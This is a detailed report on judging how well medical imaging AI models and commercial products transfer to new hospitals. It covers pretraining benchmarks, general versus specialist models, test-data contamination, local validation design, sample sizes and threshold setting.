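1. Find out how the researchers recruited patients. A consecutive or random sample of people referred with suspected disease is best. If they recruited ill and healthy people separately, ignore the published predictive value. As *UCSF's Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains, that design can't show how likely disease is before or after the test.

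2. Check who counted as healthy. Compare the share with look-alike conditions, healed disease or other illnesses with the share among the hospital's own patients.

3. List the exclusions, such as earlier surgery or poor image quality, and count how many of the last few hundred local referrals they would have removed.

4. Compare severity. STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic studies, recommends that researchers describe how severe the patients' disease was. A local radiologist can grade about 100 recent cases on the same scale. If the study gives sensitivity for each grade, weight those figures by the local shares, as with age groups.

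5. Include local cases that doctors missed at first and diagnosed later. A list compiled only from the original reports will leave out many of the subtlest cases.

6. Calculate prevalence and predictive value separately for emergency, ward, outpatient and screening patients. One average for the whole hospital could make the model's alarms look useful in a screening clinic where nearly all of them would be false.

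## Choosing between specialist and general models

Pretraining on a large collection of images usually makes a medical image model more accurate at new hospitals, but its accuracy still falls there. General multimodal models, which are not trained for a particular diagnosis, fall short of the best published results on most imaging tasks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from public images, some of which may have been in the general models' training data.

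### What pretraining changes

During pretraining, a network learns to turn each image into a list of features, usually without seeing any diagnoses. DINOv3, for example, learned from everyday pictures by giving similar features to different crops of the same picture. Image-text models learn to match each image to its caption or report. Developers then train a classifier on these features with labelled medical images, often from a single hospital.

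Training a simple classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network should help at other hospitals for two reasons. Pretraining can include images from far more machines and patients than one hospital has. The model also depends less on one hospital's labels, because the classifier may have only a few thousand parameters to learn, while the network underneath has tens of millions.

The argument against this is that the features also encode side markers, tubes and scanner texture, so a classifier trained on them at one hospital can still learn shortcuts. The small effect of chest drains on MedCLIP's results may be an example.

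Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, found that pretraining on chest X-rays gave better results than pretraining on everyday pictures, but the gap narrowed when they retrained more of the network. They trained the same small network on NIH chest X-rays after each kind of pretraining and tested it on CheXpert. With the pretrained part frozen, the AUC was 0.87 after pretraining on unlabelled chest X-rays and 0.82 after pretraining on labelled everyday pictures. When they also retrained the last part of the network, the figures were 0.88 and 0.85. They kept no records of repeated runs, so chance may explain part of these differences.

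They also tested whether features reveal an image's source. Simple classifiers could still identify which folder of a public collection an X-ray came from, although a folder isn't necessarily a hospital. Methods that removed this information also lowered diagnostic accuracy, and the one that removed the most caused the largest drop. As with patients' sex or age, the presence of this information in the features doesn't prove that a diagnosis depends on it.

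The same study trained image-text models on PadChest and tested how well they matched X-rays from elsewhere to the correct text. The correct text was among the top ten of 6,800 entries for about 14 or 15 in every 6,800 images, compared with 10 by chance. Failure to transfer alone doesn't explain this poor result, because the models had learned little even on PadChest. There, they succeeded for only 36 to 39 in every 15,000 images, again compared with 10 by chance.

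All of these results warrant some caution. A supplementary table lists average AUCs of 0.48 to 0.51 for 13 networks on CheXpert, which is no better than guessing and hard to reconcile with the 0.82 to 0.88 in the main comparison.

Pretraining on non-medical images can be useful for medical tasks. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared networks on retinal images. For diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, pretrained networks had an average AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.927 for networks trained from scratch. The best was a general network with 27.6 million parameters, narrowly ahead of RETFound, a specialist model with 303 million. RETFound led on the harder task of grading diabetic retinopathy, with an accuracy of 71%. These results are from validation images, so they don't show how well either kind of model would do at another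 clinic.

### Fifteen pretrained models on mammograms

The July 2026 benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues is a much broader test. It adds simple classifiers to 15 frozen foundation models and uses 15 public datasets from 12 countries or regions. The three tasks are grading breast density, predicting the radiologist's BI-RADS category from 1 to 5, and detecting cancer.

The table gives averages over the 15 models. The internal figures follow from the external averages and the average gaps that the paper reports.

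| Task | Classifier trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density | EMBED, US | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| BI-RADS category | VinDr-Mammo, Vietnam | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Cancer | One RSNA site, Australia | 0.61 | 0.62 |

AUC fell by 0.092 for both the density and BI-RADS classifiers, but the loss is much more serious for BI-RADS. The density classifiers lost about a fifth of their margin over random guessing, while the BI-RADS classifiers lost nearly half.

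The cancer classifiers were barely better than guessing on their own dataset, so the fact that they didn't get worse on the external sets doesn't show robustness. The internal test had only 44 examinations with cancer, so an AUC near 0.61 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 on either side. Some of the external sets were enriched with cancers or defined cancer differently, which may have made them easier.

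The type of pretraining made a difference, though not in the order one might expect:

| Pretraining | Models | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | 2 | 0.625 | 0.844 | 0.648 |
| Radiology images | 2 | 0.599 | 0.843 | 0.581 |
| Mammograms, mostly or wholly without text | 4 | 0.574 | 0.825 | 0.588 |
| Medical images with text | 3 | 0.608 | 0.844 | 0.626 |
| Mammograms with text | 4 | 0.636 | 0.855 | 0.670 |

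Mammography image-text models had the best external averages on all three tasks. For BI-RADS and cancer, that lead comes from MaMA and Mammo-FM, while the other two, Mammo-CLIP and GLAM, scored below DINOv3, which had no mammography-specific training. GLAM and MaMA both learned from EMBED, yet their cancer AUCs were 0.610 and 0.718, so the pretraining dataset can't explain the difference.

The training text may matter more. MaMA, whose text came from patient records and included density, was the best model for density. Mammo-FM, trained on radiologists' actual reports, was the best for BI-RADS, at 0.688 compared with MaMA's 0.646. Most of that advantage came from two unusual datasets, one of scanned film and one of mammograms taken with contrast dye. MaMA's text also included BI-RADS categories, and EMBED was one of the external BI-RADS sets, so that task wasn't a fully external test of MaMA.

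Training DINOv3 further on mammograms from one source, EMBED, lowered its external AUC for both cancer and BI-RADS (from 0.635 to 0.601 for BI-RADS). The AUC rose slightly only for density, the one task whose classifier was also trained on EMBED.

An internal test can still help a developer choose among pretrained models. Models that ranked high internally for BI-RADS mostly ranked high externally too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.76 for density and 0.61 for cancer. These results come from frozen networks with simple classifiers, and a fully retrained model might do better.

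### From adults to children

*From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, October 2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays, did include retraining. It compared six foundation models with two conventional networks, each with the pretrained part frozen, partly retrained or fully retrained. It trained the classifiers on adult X-rays from VinDr-CXR and tested them on 3,000 adult and 1,397 children's X-rays, using five labels that included pneumonia, tuberculosis and "no finding". The table gives the average AUC over the five labels, for adults and then for children.

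| Model | Pretraining | Frozen | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.79 |
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays with text | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.86 → 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday images | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.85 → 0.71 |
| CLIP | Everyday images with text | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays with text | 0.81 → 0.39 | 0.88 → 0.68 |
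| DenseNet-121 | Labelled everyday images | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.88 → 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Labelled everyday images | 0.74 → 0.47 | 0.75 → 0.51 |

Every model did worse on children. The two best models were pretrained on chest X-rays, but so was BioViL-T, the worst frozen model, which ranked children's X-rays less accurately than random guessing.

RAD-DINO and DINOv2 are the easiest models to compare because they have the same architecture and size. When both were frozen, RAD-DINO lost 0.13 AUC from adults to children and DINOv2 lost 0.26. After full retraining, both lost 0.14, but RAD-DINO was still 0.08 ahead on children because it had been 0.08 ahead on adults. A model can therefore be worse at a new hospital because its accuracy drops more or because it was less accurate from the start. CLIP had the smallest loss of the fully retrained models, at 0.13, but its AUC on children was 0.10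 below RAD-DINO's, so a buyer should compare models by their accuracy on the new patients rather than by how much they lose.

Retraining raised the average AUC on children from 0.61 to 0.69, but MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP got worse. This may be because retraining on adult X-rays replaced features that had also worked for children. Results could also vary a lot between runs. The fully retrained DenseNet-121 had a standard deviation of 0.08 over three runs.

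Results at a fixed threshold were even worse than ranking results. At a threshold of 0.5, the fully retrained RAD-DINO's F1 score was 0.65 on adults and 0.25 on children. F1 also depends on how common each finding is, so the gap isn't purely a loss of accuracy.

Inácio and colleagues can't say how much of the decline is due to age, partly because the children's X-rays came from a different collection. A single radiologist labelled each of them, whereas a finding counted in the adult training set if any of three radiologists reported it. Some findings were also rare in children. The adult chest X-ray product that did well overall on children shows that a large drop isn't inevitable.

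### General multimodal models against specialists

Hospitals can also use a general multimodal model to read an image without training it for the task. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, October 2026) tested four such models on 86 public text and imaging tasks. These models, which include OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text.

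The best of the four models matched or beat the best published result on 8 of the 35 imaging tasks that had a comparable one. The published result was better by a median of 0.17 on each task's own measure. The average AUC was 0.89 for recognising features such as the body part or type of scan, 0.84 for findings on flat images, and 0.69 for findings on CT or MRI scans. It was 0.90 for bleeding on head CT, but 0.59 for neck fractures and 0.54 for blood clots in the lung.

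The models may have done poorly on scans partly because of how the researchers used them. They sent each scan one slice at a time and, for yes-or-no questions, took the highest slice score as the answer for the whole scan, so one misread slice was enough to cause a false alarm. Related models that write out their reasoning had a balanced accuracy 3 to 5 percentage points higher across 32 text and 2D image tasks, but a gain of that size would close only a small part of the gap.

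The comparison also favours the specialists because many of the best published results come from models trained on images from the same dataset used to test them, while the general model had no training on the task. At a hospital new to both, the specialists' lead would probably be smaller than 0.17. If a specialist lost 0.09 there, as the density and BI-RADS classifiers did, its lead would shrink by about half.

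GPT-6 Luna Decisions was also overconfident on images. Only about 80% of its most confident answers were correct.

The larger general models have a mixed record. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026), Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, on public benchmarks. The reference model in the last column is either a specialist or an earlier general model.

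| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5 | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding medical images | 86.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Locating structures on flat images | 61.5 | 35.9 | 81.8 |
| Locating structures on 3D scans | 73.9 | 38.0 | 59.4 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 22.1 | 57.1 |

GPT-6 Astra beat the reference on two of the four tasks. It was far behind in pathology, where general models could often find a cell nucleus but not identify its type. The two general models also scored very differently, so one model's result is a poor guide to how another will perform.

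*CheXthought* (2026) tested a general model and chest X-ray models on the same external images, 300 from NIH and 300 from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal. The general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right on 95% of the normal NIH images but only 7% of the abnormal ones. On MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 76% and 4%. One of the paper's own chest X-ray models had an overall accuracy of 64%, which is better but still low. Qwen3-VL-8B is far smaller than the leading general models, so this comparison doesn't show how they would perform.

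Other direct comparisons used models that are now old. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on children's wrist fractures in August and September 2025 and found that a network trained for the task did better. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found large gains over GPT-4o on mammograms but concluded that GPT-5 was no substitute for purpose-built models.

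General models have improved quickly since then. On Japan's radiology board examination, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision (November 2023) scored 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scored 70%, according to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*. The same study found that GPT-5.1 did not score significantly higher with the images than without them. A model can infer a lot from the wording of a question, so anyone testing one should also run the questions without the images, or with the wrong ones, and check that accuracy drops.

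No published study seems to have compared the general models of late 2026 with specialist ones on unpublished hospital images. Yang et al. and Rasheed et al. both used public data, and neither group tested Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5. *ClinEdge* (2026) comes closer because 28 of its 32 difficult cases from real patients are private, but all seven systems it tested, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, are general models.

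It is also unclear whether general models lose less accuracy between hospitals than specialists do. A specialist's loss can be measured by comparing its internal and external results, but a general model without task training has no internal result. A fair test would run both at several hospitals and compare how much their accuracy varies, which the studies above don't do.

Models with either medical or general pretraining can perform worse on patients who are harder to classify. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested three medical image-text models and one general model, OpenCLIP, on tuberculosis screening. When they replaced healthy controls with people who had other illnesses, the AUC fell by 0.075 to 0.306 across the four models. On VinDr-CXR, the medical models' AUCs for telling tuberculosis from pneumonia or a lung tumour were below 0.5, so they seem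 to have detected lung abnormalities in general rather than tuberculosis.

### Were the test images in the training data?

Public test collections have been online for years, so general models may have learned from them, and companies rarely publish a full list of their models' training data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, looked for signs of this overlap in open models whose inner workings they could inspect.

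In one method, researchers searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of training data, for near-copies of test images. The search flagged 4.2% or 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a set of medical image questions, depending on which network compared the images. The researchers then looked at the 20 images that met the strictest criterion, and at least 19 of the matches showed the same view of a different patient. The search therefore found test images that resembled likely training images, but no clear evidence of copies.

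Another method uses the order of the questions in the published file. A model that was not trained on the file should assign about the same probability to its questions and answers in any order. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to nearly all of 10,000 random orders, it was probably trained on the file. All five medical and general models tested on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another question set, assigned the published order this higher probability, but an older model without medical training did not. This is evidence that the five models were trained on the text, which could raise their scores even if they had learned nothing about the images.

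The order test requires the probability a model gives to each word, which companies may not reveal. *EarlyDx* (2026) instead gave models the first half of the findings section in MIMIC radiology reports and asked them to continue. Two proprietary models reproduced a few exact phrases from the missing half, but these were short enough to be standard wording. The paper couldn't rule out earlier exposure to the reports.

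This uncertainty matters most where general models did well. Seeing the test images in training would normally raise a model's score, so it can't explain why general models did badly in pathology or on neck fractures, but it could explain part of GPT-6 Astra's 86.0 on medical image understanding. Specialists can have the same advantage, as MaMA did with EMBED.

### What speaks for each choice

For one common, well-defined task, a specialist product is the safer choice. It is more likely to have results from external testing at a stated threshold, and regulators have authorised many such products. *Between Accessibility and Reliability* notes that NICE, which advises the English health service, recommends some fracture-detection products for use in urgent care while hospitals collect more evidence. By contrast, *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on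 Chest Radiographs* notes that the commercial general models it tested are not approved medical devices.

Specialist models are also stronger where the answer depends on fine detail, as in pathology. But they report only the findings they were trained to detect, so a neck fracture model won't report a tumour.

A general model makes more sense when no specialist model covers the task or the hospital has too few labelled images to train one. Checking the body part or the quality of an image is a better first use than diagnosis, because general models are more accurate at it and a doctor can easily spot a mistake. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge if two medical images lined up. Models tuned locally for this task matched or beat the leading general models but transferred less well to other tasks. Without training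 on the task, no general model got more than 75% right when the images were shown as outlines.

A hospital or developer with labelled images can also train its own classifier on top of a foundation model. Results from the two benchmarks suggest starting with a model pretrained on the same kind of image, preferably one with good external results, and comparing it with a strong general model such as DINOv3. Testing the frozen version before any retraining makes sense because retraining made some of the best models worse on children's images, and a frozen model's scores can still be recalibrated.

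Developers are also combining specialist and general models. *Super-Generalist* (2026) describes a CT model that adds specialist knowledge to a general model, and reports a larger gain on chest scans from an outside collection than on scans from its own collection. So far, the evidence comes only from the developers' own tests.

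## Testing a product on local images

A hospital can measure how well a product works on its own patients by running it on recent local images and comparing the output with diagnoses the vendor has never seen. Published results can help narrow the choice of product, but they can't replace this test. In their European guidance, Klontzas and colleagues recommend local testing even for products with a CE mark, because the mark implies that a product is safe but not that it is clinically useful. Their example is a product that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, but if 3% of a hospital's patients have such a clot, 63% of its alarms will be false.

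Few hospitals run such tests. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* quotes Dutch researchers who say hospitals rarely have the staff or resources to compare several products before buying one.

### Planning the test

The plan starts with the product's intended use, which determines which errors matter most. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, quotes researchers in Sheffield who compared seven products for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays. They would want high specificity if a positive result sends the patient straight to CT, but higher sensitivity may be worth some extra false alarms if the product only moves X-rays up the reading list.

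The intended use also determines which patients belong in the test. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, a chest X-ray product for adults had a sensitivity of 67.2% on 2,273 X-rays of children. Excluding enlarged hearts and children aged two or under raised it to 86.4%. A hospital could rely on the second figure if it had planned before the test to use the product only on children over two, and not for enlarged hearts. If it excluded those cases after seeing the results, the figure would be too high, so the plan should list exclusions, measures and subgroups in advance.

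The hospital should then include every eligible patient from a fixed period, even those with poor-quality images. According to *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection* (2026), the Sheffield team used consecutive X-rays of 5,235 adults whose GPs referred them between July 2020 and February 2021. The team excluded patients who had opted out of data use and any later X-rays of the same person.

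The team used the decisions of the hospital's lung cancer specialists up to August 2021 as the reference standard, so it could count cancers that the original report had missed. Lung cancer was present in 1.6% of patients, and 1.4% of all patients (72) had a tumour that was visible on the X-ray in retrospect.

Testers have to decide in the plan whether to count disease that isn't visible on the image, because this can greatly change the result. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products on X-rays of patients who also had a CT scan. Of 3,573 abnormalities that radiologists confirmed on CT, only 1,981 (55%) were visible on the X-ray. A product that found 80% of the visible ones and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 80% if only visible abnormalities counted, and 44% if all of them did. Counting only visible abnormalities is fairer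 for comparing products, but the sensitivity for all abnormalities matters more to a doctor who wants to know whether a clear X-ray rules the disease out.

Researchers must also decide whether to count by patient or by each half of the chest. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) scored each half separately, 114 with a collapsed lung and 340 without. If a product marks the wrong lung, it is counted as correct for the patient, but scoring by half records both a missed collapse and a false alarm. Two halves of one chest also share positioning and exposure, so they give less information than two patients would, and Nakamura and colleagues adjusted for this.

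The vendor can install the product but should not choose the cases, or see the labels before the hospital has recorded every output. A vendor with the labels could tune the threshold to the test patients, which would make the result a poor guide to the product's accuracy on later patients.

### How many patients the test needs

For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, a 95% confidence interval requires about this many diseased patients:

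n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 after rounding up. At 2% prevalence, a hospital would need about 139 ÷ 0.02, or 6,950, consecutive examinations to find 139 positive cases. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow as the margin around a sensitivity of 0.90 gets smaller.

| Margin of error | Diseased patients | Examinations at 10% prevalence | Examinations at 2% prevalence |
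|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 6,950 |
| 3 points | 385 | 3,850 | 19,250 |

On average, 6,950 examinations will include 139 diseased patients, but by chance they could easily include as few as 116 or as many as 162. It is therefore safer to keep collecting until 139 diseased patients have been included. If the sensitivity turns out to be 0.80 instead of 0.90, the margin of error with 139 patients grows to almost 7 points. A subgroup needs its own 139 diseased patients for the same precision.

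Even the Sheffield test was small by this standard. The most sensitive product found 56 of the 72 visible cancers, or 77.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 86%.

### What enriching the sample saves and costs

A hospital could instead pick 139 patients with the disease and 139 without it, which would require 278 examinations rather than 6,950.

The main drawback of enrichment is a much less precise estimate of how many alarms will be false. With 139 healthy patients, a measured specificity of 0.90 has an interval from 0.85 to 0.95. At 2% prevalence and a sensitivity of 0.90, the share of alarms that are correct could then be from 11% to 27%. With 1,000 healthy patients, the range narrows to between 13% and 18%. Enrichment can also make the cases easier if staff pick them from old reports, and images that are several years old may come from machines the hospital has since replaced.

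A good compromise is to find patients with the disease in several years of cancer or discharge records, and to measure false alarms on a recent consecutive sample. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a test of this kind in Greater Manchester. Seven hospital trusts ran a product in shadow mode, where it processed new X-rays without affecting patients' care. The test used 1,282 past X-rays of confirmed lung cancer and 13,802 consecutive X-rays from GP referrals.

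When a disease is rare, testers can estimate specificity from the consecutive sample with almost no labels. If 1% of patients have the disease and the product flags 21% of all patients, correct alarms account for at most 1 of those 21 percentage points, so the specificity must be between about 79% and 80%.

### Running the product as installed

The hospital should test the version it will use, with the same settings and with images that reach the product by the normal route. A result for an older version may no longer apply. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the Danish test of four chest X-ray products used version 2.2 of Annalise's software, while the Sheffield team tested version 3.8.

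Default settings can hide part of the output. Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion gives each finding on a chest X-ray a confidence score from 1 to 10. According to *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, the manufacturer set it to display only findings that score 6 or more. The software also reads only back-to-front X-rays, so patients who are too ill to be X-rayed that way get no result.

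The final count must include an outcome for every examination in the sample, even those the product rejected or failed to process. Suppose 200 patients have the disease, the product rejects 20 of their images, and it flags 162 of the other 180. Its sensitivity is 90% on the images it accepted but 81% across all 200 patients. The hospital should report both figures.

Radiologists should then go through the errors. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* includes examples from Sheffield in which one product outlined a tumour but labelled it as collapsed lung, and another labelled two nodules as infection. A program that compares only the positions of the marks would count the tumour and the nodules as found, although the infection label could mislead a doctor. Three products found nothing on an X-ray with a classic sign of cancer.

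It also helps to grade how obvious the missed cases were. In *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2025), subtle abnormalities made up 66% and 70% of those the two products missed, but only 20% and 18% of those they found.

A quicker approach is to review only the cases where the product disagrees with the original report, but there can be many of these. In the LungIMPACT trial (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*), the two disagreed on 28,261 chest X-rays, or 30.3%. Expert radiologists found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. This approach can't reveal disease that both the product and the radiologist missed. The trial also found that using the product to reorder the reading list had no significant effect on the lung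 cancer pathway, which a test on stored images could not have shown.

### What independent tests have found

Products for the same task can differ widely in accuracy. Across the seven products tested in Sheffield, sensitivity for visible lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%. The original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 59.7% and a specificity of 98.6%. Three products found more of the cancers than the reports did and four found fewer. All seven raised more false alarms than the reports, with between 10 and 2,039 extra.

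Only 1.5% of one product's alarms were correct. Since 1.4% of all the patients had a visible cancer, an alarm gave a doctor almost no information.

Different thresholds explain some of the spread, because some vendors aim for few alarms and others for few missed cases. But six products gave a continuous score, and their AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, so some also ranked patients much better than others. Seven chest specialists had written 91% of the original reports, which made the reports hard to beat, so a less specialised department might gain more from a product. All the images came from one X-ray system at one centre, so the products could rank differently elsewhere.

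In the Danish test, chest radiologists who could see each patient's earlier and later images set the reference standard. The four products had similar AUCs but very different sensitivities at their preset thresholds.

| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 0.83–0.88 | 72–91% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.89–0.97 | 63–90% |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.94–0.97 | 62–95% |

The four products had similar AUCs for fluid around the lung, but at the thresholds a hospital would actually use, one detected 62% of cases and another 95%. Oxipit, which makes one of the four, published only its product's AUCs in its account of the test. Its chief medical officer found it striking how similar all the products' performance was, which is a fair description of the AUCs but not of the detection rates.

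Vendors' own tests can also use a very different mix of patients. The original test set for a Lunit chest X-ray product had 529 abnormal X-rays out of 1,015, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. In the Danish sample, about a third of the patients had one of the three findings.

Retinal products showed a similar spread in an older test. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on images from 23,724 US veterans. The researchers included every image regardless of quality, and scored the algorithms against both the original grades and a second set in which experts had settled disagreements. HealthDay (2021) reports sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9%. Between 82.7% and 93.7% of negative results were correct,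 so about one in six patients cleared by the worst algorithm should have been referred. HCPLive reports that one algorithm was less sensitive than the human screeners for proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage of the disease. The companies may have improved their algorithms since then.

Project AIR, a Dutch programme that tests commercial products, had more favourable results. Its *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR* covers nine products, tested on images from seven hospitals. Seven of the products looked for lung nodules on the chest X-rays of 386 patients, and a radiologist used CT scans to decide which patients had nodules. Four of the seven had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93, significantly above the average of 0.81 for 17 human readers. According to MedImaging, the four were Annalise, Lunit, Milvue and Oxipit.

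Annalise, Milvue and Oxipit also took part in the Sheffield test, where only three of the seven products found more cancers than the original reports. Both results can be true because the tests differed. The Dutch readers had no clinical information, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, while the Sheffield radiologists were reporting on real patients and had the referral details. The Dutch test also compared AUCs, while the Sheffield test compared what each product flagged at its own threshold. Only nine of the 17 products eligible for Project AIR were tested. If makers of weaker products were less willing to take part, its results overstate how well products on the market perform.

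### Products that held up

The two bone age products in Project AIR had slightly smaller typical errors (0.57 and 0.63 years) than the human readers (0.68 years), but the difference was not statistically significant. AuntMinnie's article on the study says instead that the products fell short.

RBfracture, a product that detects broken limbs, also did well at three hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports a test on 500 consecutive patients at each hospital, one each in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Sensitivity was between 80% and 86%, and specificity between 93% and 96%. The researchers found no significant difference between the hospitals overall, but sensitivity for wrists, hands and fingers was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two. This gap matters because hand and wrist injuries make up a large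 part of emergency work.

A product that does well on simple fractures may do poorly on other injuries. Morton's AuntMinnie article *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes a comparison in Munich of three products, including RBfracture. They did moderately to very well on straightforward fractures but poorly on multiple fractures and dislocations. For dislocations, two of the products had AUCs of only 0.62 and 0.55.

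### Setting a local threshold

A product can rank local patients well and still need a different threshold. In *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) report internal and external tests of LuAna, a product they developed with Brazil's health ministry. On 1,092 external X-rays, LuAna's AUC for atelectasis was 0.81, up from 0.77 in the internal test. But its sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.55, while its specificity rose from 0.49 to 0.87. A lower threshold would recover many of the missed cases.

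LuAna's AUC was higher in the external test than in the internal one for every finding, and it detected every collapsed lung. But this was the developers' own test, and one row of the results looks doubtful because the sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal are identical in both tests, even though the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

To set a threshold, a hospital first decides what requirement it must meet, such as a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of alarms per day. Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a method based on the Youden index. Klontzas and colleagues warn against using this method uncritically because it gives the two equal weight. At 2% prevalence there are 49 healthy patients for every ill one, so using the index can mean up to 49 extra false alarms for each additional case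 caught. That may be sensible if flagged patients next get another X-ray, but not if they next have surgery.

The right balance also depends on who acts on the result. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026), a product on its own had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.73. Eight junior doctors who used it kept a specificity of about 0.90, so they must have rejected most of its false alarms. A hospital that acted on every alarm without having a doctor check it would need a higher threshold.

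If a hospital wants a sensitivity of at least 90% and has the product's scores for 100 diseased patients, it could set the threshold so that 90 of them score above it. The hospital chose the threshold to produce that 90%, so the figure isn't a test result. Sensitivity among future patients could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%, because 100 patients give only a rough estimate of the score that 90% of diseased patients exceed. If the hospital lowers the threshold until it misses only four of the 100, there is about a 98% chance that the true sensitivity is at least 90%, but there will be more false alarms.

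The hospital then fixes the threshold and measures sensitivity and specificity on a second sample of different patients, preferably from a later period. If it changes the threshold again after seeing the results, it needs a third sample to confirm the new threshold.

Some products don't give the hospital a score, so the vendor may have to change the threshold. If a product reports many findings, the hospital can instead choose which ones should trigger an alarm. The Manchester team did this with the 124 findings that Annalise's product reports. The team's best selection, which combined the statistics with doctors' judgement, had a sensitivity of 95.9% for lung cancer and an estimated specificity of 79.1%. These figures are probably somewhat too high if the team measured them on the same X-rays it had used to choose the findings.

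### Ranking models when there are no local labels

A hospital that wants to build on a foundation model may have thousands of local images but nobody to label them. The simplest solution is to rank candidate models by their accuracy on a labelled dataset from elsewhere. In Nguyen and colleagues' mammography benchmark, such rankings were a good guide for BI-RADS categories but a weaker one for cancer.

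Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, tested a method that also uses the unlabelled local images. A candidate model scores these images, and software divides them into groups by score. For each group, the software treats every image as healthy, adds diseased images from the labelled dataset, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart. It then trains a second classifier, this time treating the whole group as diseased and adding healthy images. It tests both classifiers on labelled images set aside earlier.

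If the group really is almost all healthy, the first classifier does well because it has learned to tell healthy images from diseased ones. The second has only compared healthy images with each other, so it does badly. If the group is a mixture, the two do about equally well. A large gap between them therefore suggests that the model has put similar patients together, and the method ranks models by the size of this gap across the groups.

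Larrea and colleagues ranked six models for detecting pneumonia on PadChest, using labelled images from MIMIC-CXR, the NIH or CheXpert. With a small trained classifier on top of each model, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking with each labelled dataset, which means one pair of neighbouring models was in the wrong order. Ranking the models by accuracy on the labelled dataset was much simpler and about as good overall, with correlations of 1.000 for MIMIC-CXR, 0.829 for the NIH and 0.943 for CheXpert.

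The new method was more useful when few labelled images were available for testing. With 50 images, it gave the better ranking in all three cases, though for MIMIC-CXR its average correlation was just 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the simpler ranking.

This evidence covers one disease and one new hospital. To keep the comparison controlled, Larrea and colleagues also matched the share of PadChest patients with pneumonia to the share in each labelled dataset. A hospital without labels couldn't do this, although the researchers say the method doesn't require it. A model that relies on a shortcut could also rank high. For example, if sicker patients in the labelled dataset mostly had bedside X-rays, a model could sort local images by X-ray view instead of by disease and still produce groups that look well separated.

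The method needs each model's internal features, which a commercial product is unlikely to provide. It also only ranks the models, and the best of six may still miss half the pneumonias. The hospital therefore has to label some of its own images before it can use any of the models.

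## Adapting a model to a new hospital

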